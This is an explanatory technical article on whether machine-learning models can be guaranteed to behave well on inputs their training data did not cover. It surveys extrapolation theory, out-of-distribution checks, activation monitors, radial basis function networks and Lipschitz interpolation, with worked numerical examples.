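# Guaranteeing what a model does on inputs its training data never covered

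## Why training data leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and returns an output, such as a label or a number. Engineers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the outputs come close to the known answers for a collection of examples. Most current systems use neural networks, which have from a few dozen to many billions of parameters.

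The training examples come from the training distribution, P. In use, the model receives inputs from another distribution, Q, which may differ from P. It returns an output even for inputs far from its training examples. For example, a network fitted to an engine's behaviour between 0 and 40 degrees will return a number for 400 degrees, in the same format and just as fast. An uncovered region is a set of possible inputs with no training examples or almost none, and giving an answer there is called extrapolation.

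A guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, some property of the output holds for every input in a stated region, or with at least a stated probability. Guarantees about extrapolation matter most where a wrong output can hurt someone before anybody notices, as in aircraft or medical devices. Engineers can restrict the inputs a model may receive, choose a type of model that behaves predictably far from its data, compute every output over a region in advance, or have the system decline unfamiliar inputs. Each method has to deal with the fact that training examples determine the function where they lie but leave it mostly undetermined elsewhere.

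### Many functions fit the same examples

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the difficulty with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The other two kinds have four possible outcomes, all consistent with the six results: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever a learning method predicts for these two kinds, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case. Averaged over the four cases, every method scores 50%, including a coin toss and a method that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data.

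That is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, general versions of which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think some readers go too far in concluding from these results that no learning algorithm is better than any other. The theorems average over every conceivable labelling with equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, and its success depends on whether that bias fits the world.

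Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and that neural networks also favour simple patterns. Even networks designed for images did well on tables of airline delays. This is a good explanation of why machine learning works, but it is much less help to someone who needs a guarantee, because two simple patterns can fit the same training data and still give different predictions on inputs the data didn't cover.

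*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives x² and 4^(x−1) as a pair of this kind. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they differ by at most about 0.26 in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Enough precise measurements between 1 and 2 would distinguish these two, but other pairs are harder to distinguish. The sine function and the ninth-degree polynomial that begins its power series stay within 0.007 of each other from −π to π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

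Aguilar and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any test can tell such a pair apart using measurements from inside the training window. Let n be the number of measurements, σ the size of the random noise on each, and ε the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two candidates within the window. For any test, there is at least one candidate that it identifies correctly with probability at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015, so with a thousand measurements and noise of 0.1 the limit is 59%, not much better than guessing. This argument needs only two smooth candidates, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every conceivable world.

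An ordinary network failed to learn the sine even from noise-free data, which in principle single it out. Its error was 0.3% inside the training window and 156% between π and 3π. When Aguilar and colleagues supplied the knowledge that the curve repeats, by giving the same kind of network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both regions.

Engineers usually check a machine learning model with a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside, train on the rest, and measure the error on the examples they set aside. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe such a test as a contract that covers only average performance on future data from P, the distribution the training data came from. They found that networks trained the same way except for arbitrary choices, such as the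 random seed, could have equally good held-out scores but behave quite differently under conditions closer to real use.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the recordings and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out speech from the same collection, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a different collection they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest on the second.

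### Straight lines without end

Fitting the data does not determine the function elsewhere, but the kind of network limits the form it can take. The most studied kind consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, its output is flat on one side of a corner and sloped on the other. Adding and stacking finitely many ReLUs gives a graph made of straight pieces with finitely many corners. Training puts the corners where the data bend. Beyond the last corner, the graph continues in a straight line indefinitely.

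Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks of this kind to y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside that interval from 0.399 to 0.052, though the network never had more than twelve corners. The extra data put the corners in better places but could not make the last piece curve.

Suppose the last piece leaves the point (3, 9) with slope 6, which is the slope of x² there. Its equation is

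y = 9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

The formula 6x − 9 gives 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. For any x beyond 3, the error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 49 at x = 10, and 9,409 at x = 100. The error is small near the edge of the data, so testing there can miss the problem.

Changing the type of unit changes the error without removing it. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network of GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs level off, flattened out near 20 at one end and 23 at the other, although x² keeps growing in both directions.

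Networks with several inputs behave much the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction away from the origin. The proof covers an idealised case (infinitely wide networks, infinitely small training steps), but in their experiments the outputs of ordinary networks became nearly straight just outside the training data. They also showed that if the true function is linear and the training data surround the origin in all directions, the idealised network learns the right function everywhere, given enough data. Rocha and colleagues report similar success with |x|, which is two straight lines meeting at a corner, as long as the corner lies inside the training interval. ReLU networks extrapolate correctly when the true function is made of straight pieces and the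 training data show where they join.

### Confidence far from the data

Endless straight lines can make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, highly confident far from its training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the confidences add up to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the confidence in one class tends to 100%. The theorem needs one mild condition, that within each straight piece no two classes have scores with identical slopes.

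The proof follows the points αx as α increases, which trace a ray from the origin through x. The ray crosses a finite number of pieces, and each piece is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot re-enter a piece it has left, and it eventually enters a last piece and stays there. Inside that piece, every class's score is a straight-line function of α. Except in a vanishingly small set of directions, one class has a steeper line than all the others, and its lead grows linearly with α. Softmax exponentiates this lead. With two classes and a lead equal to α, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The argument holds whether or not the input belongs to any of the classes.

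Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. A system that declines to answer only when its confidence is low cannot catch these inputs either.

Images are a partial exception because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. The effect still appears within that limit. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the 0-to-1 range, each normally trained network still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%.

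Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text and found that outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was roughly the best single answer one could give without looking at the input, which for a classifier usually means low confidence. They explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output. This finding can hold alongside Hein and colleagues' proof that confident exceptions exist in almost every direction, because Kang and colleagues measured averages over particular collections of unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions among inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. A designer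 may reasonably make use of this tendency but cannot treat it as a guarantee.

### A bounded output and a correct one

There are two quite different things a guarantee might promise here: that the output stays within limits, or that it is right.

It is easier to guarantee that a model's output stays within limits than that it is correct. Suppose the x² network gets one extra step that replaces any output above 100 with 100 and any output below 0 with 0. Its output now lies between 0 and 100 for every possible input, and the one-line proof uses no fact about the data or the world. Meinke and Hein (2019) proved a harder result of this type in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. They altered a classifier so that its confidence falls towards an even split between the classes far from the data, with a bound derived from the fitted model and its training points.

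At x = 10, though, the clipped network still returns 51. That answer is 49 too low if the true curve is x² everywhere, but exactly right if the curve is x² only up to x = 3 and the straight line 6x − 9 from there on. Training data from between −3 and 3 are identical in both cases, so the same training run produces the same network. Inspecting the network therefore can't show which curve is the true one, and a proof that its answer is correct has to assume something about the curve outside that range.

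The assumption that links training data to other inputs can be quite general. Standard theory bounds the error on Q, the distribution where the model is used, by the error on the training distribution P plus a penalty for the distance between P and Q. More training data can shrink the error on P but not the penalty, so the bound is close to useless for a large shift. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) removes the penalty by assuming that the true function is holomorphic, a kind of smoothness so strong that the function's behaviour in one small patch fixes its behaviour everywhere it is holomorphic. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the guarantee covers a larger box, with inputs between −ω and ω. Under the paper's conditions, the error throughout the larger box shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows, apart from a term for noise in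 the data.

How far the box may stretch depends on how smooth the function is. Let B be a number that is larger for less smooth functions, and ε a fixed allowance. For the error to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples, one of the conditions is

(ζ³ − 1) · B < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

With no stretch, ω = 1 and the left side is zero. Stretching the box by a quarter makes ζ = 2, so B must be less than ε/7. Stretching it by two thirds makes ζ = 3, so B must be less than ε/26. Many equations in physics have solutions that depend this smoothly on their inputs. A function with a sudden jump just outside the training box lacks this smoothness, and no check on the training data could rule out such a jump.

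### The four parts of a guarantee

Any claim of a guarantee can be taken apart with four questions.

- Region: which inputs does it cover? "Unfamiliar inputs" is not a region, but a box with stated sides is.
- Property: what must be true of the output? Staying below a limit and being close to the truth are both properties, and people confuse them easily.
- Assumptions: what does the proof take for granted about the world, the data, the training and the machinery?
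- Probability: does the property hold for certain, and if not, what is the chance a chance of?

The table applies the questions to some of the statements above. The figure in the held-out row comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from its expected value.

| Statement | Region | Property | Assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
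| Clipped x² network | Every input | Output between 0 and 100 | The software carries out the clipping step correctly | Certain |
| Held-out test on 10,000 examples | None; an average over P | Measured error rate within 1.4 points of the true one | Future inputs come from P; independent test examples | 95%, over the draw of test examples |
| Xu and colleagues on linear functions | Every input | Output approaches the truth as data grow | True function is linear; data cover all directions; idealised training | Approaches certainty as data grow |
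| Adcock and colleagues | The stretched box | Error shrinks at a stated rate, apart from noise | True function is holomorphic and smooth enough; training finds the best fit | High, over the draw of training examples |

The last column is the easiest to misread. In Adcock and colleagues' result, the small chance of failure is the chance of an unlucky set of training examples. If the set is good, the bound holds across the whole box, however the inputs are distributed. The 95% in the held-out row concerns an average over inputs from P, so it implies nothing about a single input in an uncovered region.

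## Marking out the inputs a model may be trusted on

The simplest way to deal with an uncovered region is to stop using the model there. An envelope is an explicit boundary around the inputs on which a model may be used, with a test for whether a new input lies inside it. The system rejects any input outside the boundary and does something else. On its own, an envelope guarantees only that the model's answers have no effect outside the boundary. It is mainly used to define the region where other guarantees apply, such as a measured error rate or a proof about the network. If the boundary is too loose, it lets in inputs that the training data never covered, and the error rate measured on that data doesn't apply to them.

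### Five tests on two inputs

A model might have two inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as the readings of two temperature sensors on the same engine. If the two readings always lie within 0.05 of each other in the training data, the examples fall in a thin band along the diagonal of the unit square. The rest of the square is two right triangles with legs of 0.95, so the band covers 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the square.

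A range check records the lowest and highest training value of each input and accepts anything in between. It takes very little compute, and anyone can read the limits and argue about them. But it accepts the empty 90% of the square, including (0.9, 0.1), a pair of readings that probably means one sensor has broken. More inputs make this much worse. Suppose there are ten, and each of the other nine stays within 0.05 of the first. For a given value of the first input, each of the others has a window about 0.1 wide, so the band fills roughly 0.1⁹, or a billionth, of the ten-dimensional box that the range check accepts.

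The convex hull is tighter. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training examples. An input is inside if it is a weighted average of training examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A computer can search for such weights by linear programming. This avoids building the hull, which can have around n^(d/2) faces for n points in d dimensions. The hull rejects (0.9, 0.1), since any average of points in the band is also in the band. It does badly when the data have a hole. Suppose nobody ran the engine at medium temperatures, so no example has a first input between 0.3 and 0.7. The hull still accepts (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8).

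Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from the average training example, in units of how much the data vary in that direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For the full band, without the hole, the formula comes to roughly

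D² = ((average − 0.5) / 0.289)² + (difference / 0.029)²,

where "average" and "difference" refer to the two readings, and 0.289 and 0.029 are their standard deviations. The point (0.9, 0.1) has an average of 0.5 and a difference of 0.8, so its D is about 28. No point in the band has a D above 2.5.

Statisticians often use a closely related measure called leverage. For a linear regression with an intercept, fitted to n examples, the leverage of an input is h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), and the variance of the fitted value there is h times the noise variance. A common rule is to reject any input with a leverage above 3(d + 1)/n, which is three times the average over the training examples. With 1,000 examples and two inputs, the limit is 0.009, and (0.9, 0.1) has a leverage of about 0.77. But both measures treat the data as one ellipse, so they can't detect holes in it. For example, the point (0.5,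 0.5) is at the mean, where D is zero, so it gets the best score of any input.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training example does catch the hole. The test accepts an input if some example lies within a radius r, here 0.05. No example can be closer than 0.25 to (0.5, 0.5), and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.53 from the band, so the test rejects both. However, the system has to keep the whole training set and search it for each new input. A single faulty reading in the training data also makes the test accept every input within r of it. Using the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest example fixes this. It also turns the test into a rough estimate of density, since neighbours are far away where density is low, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) notes.

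A density check estimates how much training data lies near an input. The usual method places a small bump on every training example, adds up the bumps, and rejects an input where the total is below a threshold. The result depends on the width of the bumps. If the input (0.5, 0.5) is at least 0.25 from every training example, then bumps of width 0.05 add up to almost zero there. With a width of 0.25, the nearest example may be only one width away, and the check may well accept the input.

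| Test | Work for one new input (n examples, d inputs) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5), in the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range per input | 2d comparisons | Accepts | Accepts |
| Convex hull | A linear program with n unknowns | Rejects | Accepts |
| Covariance or leverage | About d² multiplications | Rejects | Accepts |
| Nearest example, r = 0.05 | About n × d multiplications | Rejects | Rejects |
| Density, width 0.05 | About n × d multiplications and n exponentials | Rejects | Rejects |

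None of these tests can rule out a sudden jump in the true function, so an input's closeness to the training data is evidence about the model's error only if there is also a limit on how fast the function and the model can change.

### Bishop's density check

Density checks for neural networks go back to work on oil pipelines in the early 1990s. Some pipelines carry water and gas along with the oil, and a network can estimate the flow from sensor measurements. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that industry was slow to use such networks because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use, and named novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. Bishop proposed a numerical measure of novelty and studied, on the pipeline data, how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs. *Density of States Estimation for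 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the rule of estimating the density of the training inputs and flagging any input whose log-density falls below a threshold. Many later methods use or modify this rule.

The rule has a derivation, which Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, set out. Suppose a share α of inputs comes from some novel source, and that this source spreads its inputs evenly, with constant density c. If the training density is p(x), Bayes' rule gives

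P(novel | x) = αc / (αc + (1 − α) p(x)).

The probability that an input is novel rises as the density p(x) falls, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. In the two-sensor example without the hole, p is about 10.3 inside the band and zero outside. If novel inputs are spread evenly over the square, their density c is 1. If the share of inputs that are novel, α, is 1%, an input outside the band is certainly novel, and an input inside it has about a 0.1% chance of being novel. The check would let through the 10% of novel inputs that land in the band.

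A density threshold can fail to reject novel inputs when they are less spread out than the training data. Zhang and Wischik consider training data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and novel data from one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.1, the average log-density under the training distribution is −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the novel data. The novel inputs therefore look more typical than the training inputs, and any threshold that keeps most of the training data will accept practically all of them.

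Accepting inputs near zero arguably does no harm in this example, because the training data cover them well. The same argument is weaker for images. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that a density model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no right answer for a house number.

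### Envelopes in chemistry and aviation rules

Chemists use models to predict properties of a substance, such as its toxicity, from the structure of its molecules, which can make an animal test unnecessary. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, agreed on five principles for judging such models. One is that a model needs a defined "domain of applicability", meaning the kinds of chemicals for which its predictions have a stated reliability. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company may submit a prediction in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met.

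The OECD's guidance allows more than one way to draw the boundary. Modellers use all the tests above, applied to descriptors, which are numbers computed from the molecule, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. They often add a check on the molecule's structure, because molecules with similar descriptors can have different toxic effects. An organophosphate insecticide may have a similar weight and solubility to the simple alcohols in a model's training set, but it poisons by blocking an enzyme in the nerves, which those alcohols don't do. A rule that every chemical group in the molecule must also occur in the training set would reject it.

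*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguish a system's operational domain from its operational design domain. The operational domain describes the conditions in which the whole system will work. The operational design domain applies only to the machine-learning part, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says developers must define it to capture the conditions in which that part has to operate. For a camera system that finds runways, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to certain airports. The operational design domain would add details such as the angle of the sun, the blur in the image and the width of the runway. European guidance on machine learning in spacecraft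 uses the same concept.

EASA is still developing its rules for AI. *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), from the Czech CAA, records that EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. The proposal is generic and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to write the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still working towards those specific requirements in September 2026. In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

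A declared domain makes it possible to check whether the training data cover it, and operators can use it to decide when to leave the system switched off. But if it is only a list of ranges, it can miss gaps in how conditions combine, as any range check can. The list may include both snow and a low sun, while the training data contain no runway with both. The declaration also describes weather and runways, but the model receives pixels, so software that has to reject unfamiliar images during a flight needs a test that works on pixels or on something computed from them.

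### The convex hull in high dimensions

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued that when inputs are as large as images, almost every new one lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If they are right, a test that accepts only inputs inside the hull would reject nearly everything, including ordinary inputs the model handles well.

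Suppose, for example, that each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that there are 10,000 training examples. A new input from the same source will be about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. The training examples' positions along the direction of the new input follow the standard normal distribution, so the furthest of the 10,000 reaches only about 4 in that direction. No average of the training examples can therefore equal the new input. It would take more than 10²⁰⁰ examples before even one was likely to reach 31.6 in that direction.

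Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in standard image collections and in the features that trained networks compute from images, even though real images are not independent random numbers. Networks do well on held-out images from these collections, so an input's being outside the hull is weak evidence that a model will fail on it. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that this definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise.

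The objection is good against the hull but doesn't apply to envelopes in general. Suppose 1,000 training examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A new point on the circle, midway between two examples, lies outside their hull by about five millionths, so a hull test rejects it. The same test accepts the centre of the circle, which is at distance 1 from every example. A nearest-example test with a radius of 0.01 correctly accepts the new point and rejects the centre. A prediction's reliability usually depends on whether there are examples nearby, which the hull doesn't measure.

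The other tests also have trouble in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent numbers, the input that is zero in every position is about 29 away from the nearest of the 10,000 training examples, and nothing in the training data looks like it. But it lies within every range and inside the hull, and its covariance distance is close to zero. The true density there is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical training example, an effect Zhang and Wischik use to warn against reading low density as a lack of samples. The nearest-example test accepts this input too, because training examples are typically about 41 from their own nearest neighbours, so any radius large enough to accept ordinary inputs also accepts this one.

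Engineers therefore usually run these tests on a much shorter list of features that a network computes from the input. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) does this for engineering shapes. Its network encodes a new shape, and the system compares the code with those of all the shapes in its database. It measures the distance to the nearest code, the average distance to several, and the closest match in direction. It sets the thresholds from the distances and similarities among the shapes already in the database.

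Detectors that rely on a network's features can miss unfamiliar inputs, because training for one task doesn't push a network to keep information that the task doesn't need. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested how much this matters with networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. They held back a whole group of materials, such as all the oxides or all the cubic crystals, and trained on the rest. They then tested whether 15 detectors, including nearest-example, covariance and density checks, could use the networks' features to tell the two groups apart. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random held-back material as more novel than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Over 264 combinations of task, network and group, the best detector averaged 53.1%.

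Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features with the correct answers supplied, which no real detector would have. These averaged only 54.3%, so in most cases the features seem to have held little of the information a detector needed, at least in a form these classifiers could use. The networks had higher errors on the held-back groups in only 153 of the 264 combinations, and distance and density checks did better where the rise in error was larger. Declining to predict for the materials with the highest novelty scores also helped somewhat, achieving between 14% and 37% of the improvement that a perfect choice of which predictions to drop would have brought over a random one.

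### Envelopes around a network's activations

Some monitors use the values of individual neurons, usually in the network's last few layers, to mark out which inputs to trust. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training data through a trained classifier and record what each neuron in the chosen layers outputs. For each class, they group these values into clusters and draw the smallest box that contains each one. The monitor guarantees only that an accepted input's values fall inside one of the boxes for its assigned class. In the paper's worked example, inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 on one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on another. If the network assigns a new input to that class, the monitor accepts it if its values are 0.03 and 0.35 but warns if they are 0.2 and 0.35. A laptop monitored 10,000 images of handwritten digits in about two seconds.

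By construction, the monitor never warns about an input used to build the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from the known classes could enlarge them, every warning means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. However, no finite dataset can show that the boxes have converged. In their traffic sign experiments, which had fewer than 1,000 images per class, they widened the boxes by 10% because they had too little data.

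*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor that provably tolerates small changes to the training examples. Instead of recording one value per neuron for each training example, the method computes a range that is certain to contain the neuron's value if the example changes by up to Δ in every coordinate. The monitor's boxes cover all of these ranges. Cheng thereby proves soundness, meaning that if the monitor warns, no training example lies within Δ of the new input. The engineer can measure this distance on the raw input or at an earlier layer of the network.

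The theorem guarantees only that when the monitor warns, no training example was close to the input. A monitor that never warns also satisfies it, so an input that raises no warning may still be far from every training example. Cheng found something similar in practice, where some monitors with no false alarms raised very few warnings of any kind. Boxes also share a problem with the range check, because a new input can fall inside a box even if it combines neuron values that never occurred together in training.

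Cheng tried the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that steered by camera. The best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images in normal conditions and warned substantially more often about darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. The version with the proof cut false alarms to 0.125% and detected about as many of the abnormal scenes. At 30 images a second, that is a drop from about eleven false alarms a minute to about two, which is still a lot if the car brakes at every warning.

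An earlier design, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), records only whether each ReLU in a layer is on (above zero) or off. It stores every pattern that correctly classified training images produced, and warns if a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ places. The table gives the results for handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

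| Allowed differences, γ | Images with a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all errors that drew a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

Loosening the monitor makes each warning more likely to mark a real error, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. Cheng and colleagues loosened a monitor for stop signs until it warned on 4.58% of images, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. The images came from the same collections as the training data, so these figures measure how well the monitor catches ordinary mistakes, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

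On-off patterns can also fail very far from the data. Suppose the network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 has a single layer of ReLUs, with all its corners inside that interval. No ReLU switches on or off beyond the last corner, so x = 3, x = 10 and x = 1,000,000 all produce the same pattern. If x = 3 was a training example, that pattern is already stored, so the monitor gives no warning at x = 10, where the network's answer is far too low. A box around the same neurons' values would give a warning, because at least one of those values keeps growing as x does.

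## Choosing a model whose outputs stay bounded away from the data

An envelope checks inputs but does not change the model. If an unfamiliar input gets past the check, a ReLU network may still extend its last linear trend, and its answer can be wrong by any amount. Engineers can instead choose a model whose output has a known limit for every input, so that a missed input does less damage. Many of these models are local, meaning that their output at a point depends mainly on nearby training examples. Where there are none nearby, their output settles at a value the engineer knows in advance.

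### Radial basis function networks

Each unit in a radial basis function network has a centre, which is a point in the input space, and a width σ. For an input at distance d from the centre, the unit outputs exp(−d²/σ²), which is 1 at the centre, 0.37 one width away and about 0.0001 three widths away. The network's output is a constant, called the bias, plus a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

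Suppose the bias is 4 and there is one unit, with centre 3, width 1 and weight 5. The output is 9 at x = 3, 5.84 at x = 4, 4.09 at x = 5, and almost exactly 4 at x = 10. With more units, the output still returns to the bias a few widths away from every centre. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so for any input the network's output is at least the bias plus all the negative weights and at most the bias plus all the positive ones.

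As with the clipped x² network, these limits don't make the output accurate. If the truth is x², the default output of 4 is 96 too low at x = 10, almost twice the error of the ReLU network's straight line. The radial network's advantage is that the engineer knows what it will output far from the data and can plan for it.

### A network that reports its own extrapolation

Leonard, Kramer and Ungar (1992), in *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds*, added reliability measures to a network of this kind and called it the validity index network. It indicates when it is extrapolating and estimates how large its error may be. The patent on the method, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar's *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, gives the procedure:

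1. Train networks with different numbers of units and different widths, each time leaving out some of the examples. Record the error on every example from a network that didn't train on it, and keep the design with the lowest average error.
2. Retrain that design on all K examples. A clustering algorithm places the centres, the distances between neighbouring centres set the widths, and linear regression finds the weights.
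3. For each unit h, add up its outputs over all the training examples. The total, n_h, is the effective number of examples near that unit. Dividing n_h/K by the unit's volume gives the local density of the data, ρ_h.
4. For each unit, compute a 95% error limit from the errors recorded in step 1, counting each example in proportion to the unit's output for it.

For a new input, the network gives its prediction, the largest output of any unit, an error limit and a density. If a_h is the output of unit h, the density is

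ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h).

Far from every centre, the numerator of this fraction goes to 0 and the denominator goes to 1, so the density goes to 0. The network counts as extrapolating if the largest unit output is below 0.5, which happens when the input is more than about 0.83 widths from every centre. A stricter rule is to flag any input whose density is below the lowest density found at a training example.

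In one test, the network learned a noisy sine curve from 50 examples between −1 and 1. The first rule flagged inputs below −1.27 or above 1.09, and the density rule flagged those below −1.1 or above 0.99.

A second test simulated a chemical reactor. Above 434 kelvin, heating the feed lowers the amount of product instead of raising it, so a controller that relied on the model there would correct in the wrong direction. Kramer and colleagues trained the network on an hour of normal operation, then tested it on a run in which the feed temperature began to climb after 15 minutes. The predictions went wrong after about 22 minutes, at about the same time as the density fell below its lowest training value. The largest unit output didn't drop clearly below 0.5 until 30 minutes.

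The error limit is much less useful far from the data. It is an average of the units' limits, weighted by each unit's share of the total output. Far from the data, all the outputs are tiny, but the nearest unit's share approaches one, so the error limit levels off at that unit's limit however far the input goes. The error limit alone therefore doesn't show that an input is far from the data. It also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, which may not be quite true, according to the patent.

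### Lipschitz interpolation

Bounding the error itself requires an assumption about the true function. A simple one is a limit on how fast the function can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For example, if a tank is at 20 degrees and its temperature can't change by more than 2 degrees a minute, in five minutes it will be between 10 and 30 degrees.

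Lipschitz interpolation applies this reasoning to all the training examples at once. If example i has input x_i and output y_i, and d is the distance between two inputs, the true value at x lies between

the largest of y_i − L·d(x, x_i) and the smallest of y_i + L·d(x, x_i).

The prediction is the midpoint of the interval of values that all the examples allow. Suppose the examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and L = 2. At x = 0.5, the first example allows values from −1 to 1 and the second allows 0 to 2, so the true value is between 0 and 1. At x = 3, the first allows −6 to 6 and the second allows −3 to 5, so the interval is −3 to 5 and the prediction is 1.

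Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, explains that the midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error. This error is never more than L times the distance to the nearest example. The prediction also never leaves the range of the training outputs. If example j sets the lower limit, y_j − L·d, then the upper limit is at most y_j + L·d, so the midpoint is at most y_j. Likewise, the midpoint is at least the output of the example that sets the upper limit. In the example above, the prediction therefore stays between 0 and 1 for every x, even though the interval around it keeps widening as x moves away from the data.

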